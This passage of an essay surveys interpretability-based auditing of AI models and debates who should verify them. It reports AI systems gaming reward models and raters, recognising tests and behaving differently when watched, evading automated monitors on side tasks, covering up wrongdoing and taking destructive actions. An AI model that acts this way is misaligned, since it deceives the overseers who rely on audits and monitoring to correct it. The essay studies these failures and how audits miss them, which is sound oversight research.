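Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing test on a model with a known objective. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to seek high scores from its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional research paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The target had learned to exploit 47 of these biases. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to identify both the target's odd habits and the objective behind them.

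According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and without access to the training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

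This is the most direct evidence that looking inside a model can reveal what it is optimizing. It also means the auditor missed the objective at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit would help, because if each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the objective, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of 20 runs found it. But on average only two or three of the 20 reports would be right, and the auditor of a real model would have no known answer to check them against.

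Two features of the test made the objective easier to find. The model had been trained on documents that described its motive, so the verbalizer, which started as a copy of that model, could draw on those descriptions. The payslip assistant would not have been trained on such documents. The researchers also knew which part of the network to examine, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle. They trained the verbalizer on activations from there. When they trained it on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

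Searching the training data could work even better. Auditors who could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional documents, often found those documents almost immediately, and the new tool didn't improve their results.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

An auditor also needs to know whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test.

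By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned in its written output that it might be in a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations on its website.

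Because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a response, the measure is sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of responses. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than one in a thousand, at least on ordinary text. The measure can also miss real cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote down its suspicions more often than the descriptions showed them, because 50 positions cover only a small part of a long response.

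To check the measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, and the figure fell or stayed the same. They also altered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the figure moved in the expected direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that these checks show that something in the model differs between tests and real use, but object that it could be a response to artificial wording or a familiar question format rather than a belief about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend using the figures only to compare one set of conditions with another.

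### False descriptions with good scores

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements were more reliable when they concerned a text's general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several positions. They advise auditors to read for themes and confirm anything important by another method.

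Those findings concern statements about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against it. An auditor is more interested in statements about the model's reasoning, but has no text to check those against. Šekrst and Geld point out that the advice to confirm findings independently is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most, such as hidden objectives, where other methods may not be available.

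A description of a model's activations can get a good reconstruction score even if it includes a false claim or omits relevant information. Suppose a description mentions words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" might be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. Similarly, a description of the payslip assistant's activations could mention a forged payslip, leave out the calculation about the rater, and still score well.

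Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much individual claims affect the reconstruction score. The study changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a publicly released tool for Qwen-2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The score seems to depend mainly on the gist of a description. The test wasn't very sensitive, so the 2% figure is a lower bound, but even four times as many would be less than a tenth. A claim that doesn't affect the score may still be true, but the score gives an auditor little reason to believe it.

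In a separate experiment on small artificial models, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor regularly developed private codes, in which false wording carried information between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in their own tools and found little sign of it. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

Researchers have made some progress in making the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which substantially improved the accuracy of claims they could check against the text. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had the reconstructor predict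 a range of possible activations instead of one. This limited the growth of false claims without making the descriptions less informative.

A better reconstruction score doesn't always mean a more useful tool. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed how a model solved mathematics problems when it didn't write out its working. Performance on this test improved early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving.

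### Checking explanations by experiment

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps anyone predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, investigated thousands of unexpected behaviours that nobody had implanted. In one, Google's model Gemma misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. The code produced numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the upper limit as 9. The names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

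The researchers used experiments like this to test three white-box tools. An AI predictor read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Some predictors could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers measured accuracy by the probability that a predictor would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. For Gemma, adding a tool changed this probability by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second target model and for predictors from three companies.

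The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely revealed the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the change did alter the behaviour. This would be a serious limitation in an audit of the payslip assistant, because an auditor couldn't tell from descriptions that mentioned both a forgery and a rater whether the thought of the rater had affected the answer.

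Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much the tool had contributed to the May 2026 case studies. They described four of the behaviours to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts for every behaviour and both models. For the switch from English to Russian, one model's first guess was right nine times out of ten. The tool may still have saved the researchers time by pointing them to one hypothesis over others, but they could probably have thought of the faulty training data without it.

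The null result has limits too. The test covered only behaviours whose causes the researchers could isolate by editing the prompt, and anyone who can do that doesn't need a white-box tool. Auditors most need one for questions that editing the prompt can't answer, such as whether unspoken awareness of a test affected a model's behaviour. Unlike an auditor, the predictors also couldn't alter activations and observe the effect. All three tools read activations, so methods that trace how a model's weights produce an output might do better.

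### Implanted and natural behaviours

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason why such tools did better in auditing tests than on natural behaviours. Training a model narrowly to implant a behaviour often leaves traces in its activations that are unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator who sees an out-of-place concept has a good lead. But the cause of a natural behaviour may be an ordinary feature of the prompt, such as the name "max", that does not stand out.

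How a behaviour is implanted also makes a large difference to how easily it can be found. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the quirk was much easier to find with white-box tools in some versions than in others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had blended them into a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural behaviour develops, or when the model had picked them up by imitating another model's answers.

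Natural behaviours could also be easier to find. The models in AuditBench were trained not to admit what they did, whereas nobody had taught Claude to hide its habit of answering in Russian, and any user could see it. Success rates from auditing tests are therefore useful for comparing tools on the same models, but they don't measure what share of real hidden objectives a tool would find.

According to Barez and colleagues, the wider assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested. They also report that current mechanistic tools give AI investigators no clear advantage, but they cite Karvonen and colleagues for this, so their report isn't independent evidence.

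### AI agents as readers

In most of these tests, an AI agent received the explanations, partly because of the volume of text. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token response would produce about five million tokens. No human auditor could read that much for one response, let alone for thousands.

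*Agentic-imodels* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have spent decades designing models for human readers, and argues that AI agents will increasingly need tools designed for them. Its tests use language models as the readers, and it acknowledges that the results may not show what people would understand. The earlier question of whether one explanation can suit both an engineer and a loan applicant therefore now extends to AI agents.

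More capable agents may also need less help. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the essays. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the essays alone, so the descriptions would have had less to add.

AI auditors have their own weaknesses. In the search for the hidden objective, auditors with access to all the training data did worse than those who could search only the early part. They apparently assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and spent most of their time there. An auditor may also know the answer in advance, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original paper on the model being audited.

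An agent's report usually still goes to a person, who may not be able to repeat the work. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that these tools reveal a model's true thoughts will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence. Detection rates so far are too low to justify treating absence as proof. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If an auditor who would detect such an objective 15% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.085 / 0.985, or about 8.6%.

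## Who should do the verifying

Developers and auditors have different information and skills and want different results, though people who want AI systems verified often mention them together. A clean audit report is worth less if its author hoped to find nothing. Regulators could also do the verifying.

### Developers, auditors and regulators

A developer has the weights, the training data and the staff who built the model. When Anthropic suspected that faulty training data was behind Claude's answers in Russian, it could search that data and find the examples, which no outsider could have done. A developer can also check a model early. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use an early version widely, on 24 February. It published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. An auditor who started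 work only then could not have prevented any damage the model did to the company's own systems during those six weeks.

The developer also wants to use or sell the model. If managers at the hypothetical lender asked for the postcode flag, an engineer who finds it in the formula may not think it needs reporting.

An outside auditor has less reason to overlook a problem, but she depends on the lender for access and usually for her fee. She may also lack the skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Krywko also reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of this kind.

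Regulators have nothing to sell, and some, such as the EU's AI Office, can compel a company to cooperate. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a pre-release review of certain advanced models, but the review is voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). A rejected draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued the same month that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

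Regulators have mostly worked from documents, though this is changing. Anthropic let government organisations and other outsiders test Mythos Preview itself, and used their results in its risk assessment.

### What a system card tells an outsider

Everyone else has the system card, a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. The card for Mythos Preview devotes about 32 pages to white-box analyses of the model's activations during training, its destructive actions, two cases in which it covered up wrongdoing, and its unspoken awareness of tests and graders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6 uses activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which map how internal features contribute to an output.

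Anthropic discloses some unflattering findings in the system card, including that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. This counts in favour of Anthropic's honesty, but readers can't tell what it left out and can reproduce only some of the results it reported.

| Evidence in the card | Who could repeat it for Opus 4.6 | Who could repeat it for Mythos Preview |
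|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the final version | Anyone with access to the public model, for many tests | Anthropic, its chosen testers and, within limits, partners using the model for cybersecurity |
| Behaviour of earlier versions | Anthropic and any testers it gave them to | Anthropic and any testers it gave them to |
| Internal activations | Anthropic and anyone it gives access to them | Anthropic and anyone it gives access to them |

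Anthropic ran all the Opus 4.6 evaluations itself, except those it credits to outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. In both cards, the outsiders' alignment tests appear under behavioural evidence, and no heading on white-box work names an outside tester. Outsiders can test the methods on other models, as Dingeto did with a natural language autoencoder for a publicly available model. Such tests help them judge how far to trust the methods in general, but don't let them confirm what Anthropic found in Claude.

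Anthropic corrected the Mythos card the day after publishing it. It removed an Opus 4.6 quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview, and it revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Someone who had that version could have spotted the discrepancy, but probably only someone with Anthropic's records could have spotted the misattributed quotation.

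Other conclusions depend on the judgement of staff. Anthropic had used benchmark thresholds to rule out that a model could automate its entry-level research jobs, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully do such a job with the tools then available or expected soon. These employees probably know the work better than any auditor, but they work for the company that wants to release the model, and readers of the system card can't question them.

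### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before AI companies did. OpenAI described its own use of them in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 statement of its safeguards. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

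The lender might argue in its safety case that its payslip assistant can safely replace manual checks because raters marked all 1,000 of the assistant's test answers correct, the raters' marks are accurate, and real payslips resemble the tested ones. A system card might include only the first of these reasons. A fraud investigator who saw the whole argument would probably object to the second, because she knows that untrained staff miss skilled forgeries. The lender would then have to defend the raters' accuracy or drop the claim.

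The lender still chooses which premises to write down. If it never thought of the raters as a weak point, it might leave out the second premise, and someone would have to notice that it was missing. An outsider can do this only if she can read the safety case and examine the evidence behind it.

### The auditors the Accord requires

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an outside checker under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives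 the reports.

The Accord, signed on 29 September 2026, set no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
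| January 2027 | Put minimum standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The Accord's commitments are voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The Accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

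None of the deadlines covers what the auditors may see. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House on what the controls should monitor but gives no terms of access either. Each company will presumably negotiate those terms with the auditor it hires.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, ask it to examine only a few of them, and still keep the same promise as a developer that paid for a thorough examination by a firm with no ties to it. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these matters undefined.

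The auditor's task, assessing whether the controls work, is also narrower than finding out what a model is optimizing. Suppose the lender has a control that raises an alarm when raters mark fewer than 95% of the payslip assistant's answers right. An auditor could confirm that the raters did their job, the software counted their marks correctly and the alarm works. But the assistant that optimizes for being rated correct would never set off the alarm, because raters mark all its answers right. To find the fault, the auditor would need permission to question whether the control measures the right thing.

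### Who chooses the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Even if all auditors were equally good, it could gain by choosing among their reports. Suppose each auditor has a 60% chance of finding a certain fault, independently of the others. One auditor would then have a 40% chance of giving a clean report. If the company hires three and shows its board only the most favourable report, the board's chance of seeing a clean one rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If the company has to show all three, the chance that at least one reveals the fault is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, compared with 60% for a single auditor.

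Anthropic has proposed legal rules that address part of this problem. Developers of the most capable models would have to use one or more outside evaluators without financial ties to the company. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient ones, a system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The developer's fee would presumably still be a financial tie, but evaluators would have less reason to please a company that couldn't choose them again.

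The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific than the Accord. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators in good time and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a lot if qualified auditors are scarce, and a company that uses it has to take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code also calls for evaluation teams to have adequate access to the model, and companies send the AI Office a report on the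 model, normally before release.

### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't examine a system rigorously. It distinguishes this black-box access from white-box access and from outside-the-box access, which is information about how a company built and deployed the system. The payslip assistant shows what each kind of access might reveal.

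| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could discover about the payslip assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | It approves skilled forgeries, if she brings some |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (how small internal changes would affect the output) | It may be working out whether a rater would notice |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and results of internal tests | Raters marked skilled forgeries as genuine, so training rewarded approving them |

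White-box access also lets an auditor attack the model more effectively or retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards. Because auditors' access can vary so much, Casper and colleagues want them to disclose what access they had and which methods they used.

The evidence on auditing tools gives some support for outside-the-box access, such as access to training data. White-box tools often failed to help an AI investigator, but auditors who could search the early training data often found a planted objective almost immediately. A company that gave its auditor activations but not training data might be withholding the more useful of the two, at least until white-box tools improve.

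Companies have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and perhaps remove its safeguards. A competitor could learn a lot from the training methods. Training data can also be private. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on data from users who had agreed to this, but they may not have expected an auditor to read their conversations. Barez and colleagues also list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. But if only the company sees the weights and data, the public has to trust the company's own account of what it found.

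### Working on the developer's premises

Most of the security risk comes from letting the weights leave the company's computers. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let an auditor study a model without taking a copy. For example, she could run her own analyses on those computers at a secure site, under a contract that makes her liable for leaks.

Amodei proposed a version of this in September 2026. Krywko reports that outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, and that Anthropic would give them access similar to its own risk teams' and let them publish their findings. Amodei mainly wanted them to verify that companies were slowing the development of more capable models, but the same access would help someone looking for a hidden objective.

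Chiodo warns against auditors having a desk and a badge at the company and going for drinks with its staff on Fridays, because people find it hard to criticise their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. Auditors would therefore have to spend time with the employees who might win them over. Moving auditors between companies every few months might help, though each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

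A company that watches an auditor work also learns what she tests for, and could train its next model to pass those tests. The auditor could keep some tests to herself until the last day, or run them on a machine whose logs the company can't read.

An auditor on the premises may also get different behaviour from the model if it identifies her as an employee. The nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. When the person appeared to be an AI lab employee, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically, though the effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. The auditor should at least be able to pose as an ordinary customer. Chiodo would go further and sample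 the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that checking random samples doesn't let anyone anticipate a new problem.

Anthropic would keep the power to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what auditors publish, but not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this power has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. If an auditor and a developer disagreed about a redaction, they could take it to an authority or court, as the Court of Justice required for disputed trade secrets in CK's case. That would require an authority with the power and expertise to decide.

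Supervised access therefore seems a good way to address the fear that weights will be stolen, and better than giving auditors documents or black-box access. It won't make an auditor independent unless other rules protect her appointment, her tests and her right to publish.

### The people who decide on release

The people who do the verifying usually don't decide what to do about the result. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate internal team criticised it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then decided which safety standard the model required. Under the Accord, the readers will include directors, some of whom may never have trained a model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the public and customers to have "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend" (quoted in The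 Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

Desai wants audit reports to make their scope, limits and main findings clear enough for boards, regulators and customers to judge how much confidence to place in them. These readers need much of what explainable AI originally promised to people outside the engineering team. A director who reads "We found no hidden objective" will be far too reassured if they don't know that the method misses most hidden objectives, even though the statement is clear and may be true. The auditor should include the detection rate in the same sentence, or say that nobody knows it.

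The explanation should also help its readers decide what to do. The directors who approve the lender's payslip assistant can't interpret its activations any better than the loan officer can. The auditor could tell them that the assistant approves forgeries good enough to fool the staff, and that, until the lender fixes this, someone should phone the applicant's employer before approving a large loan.
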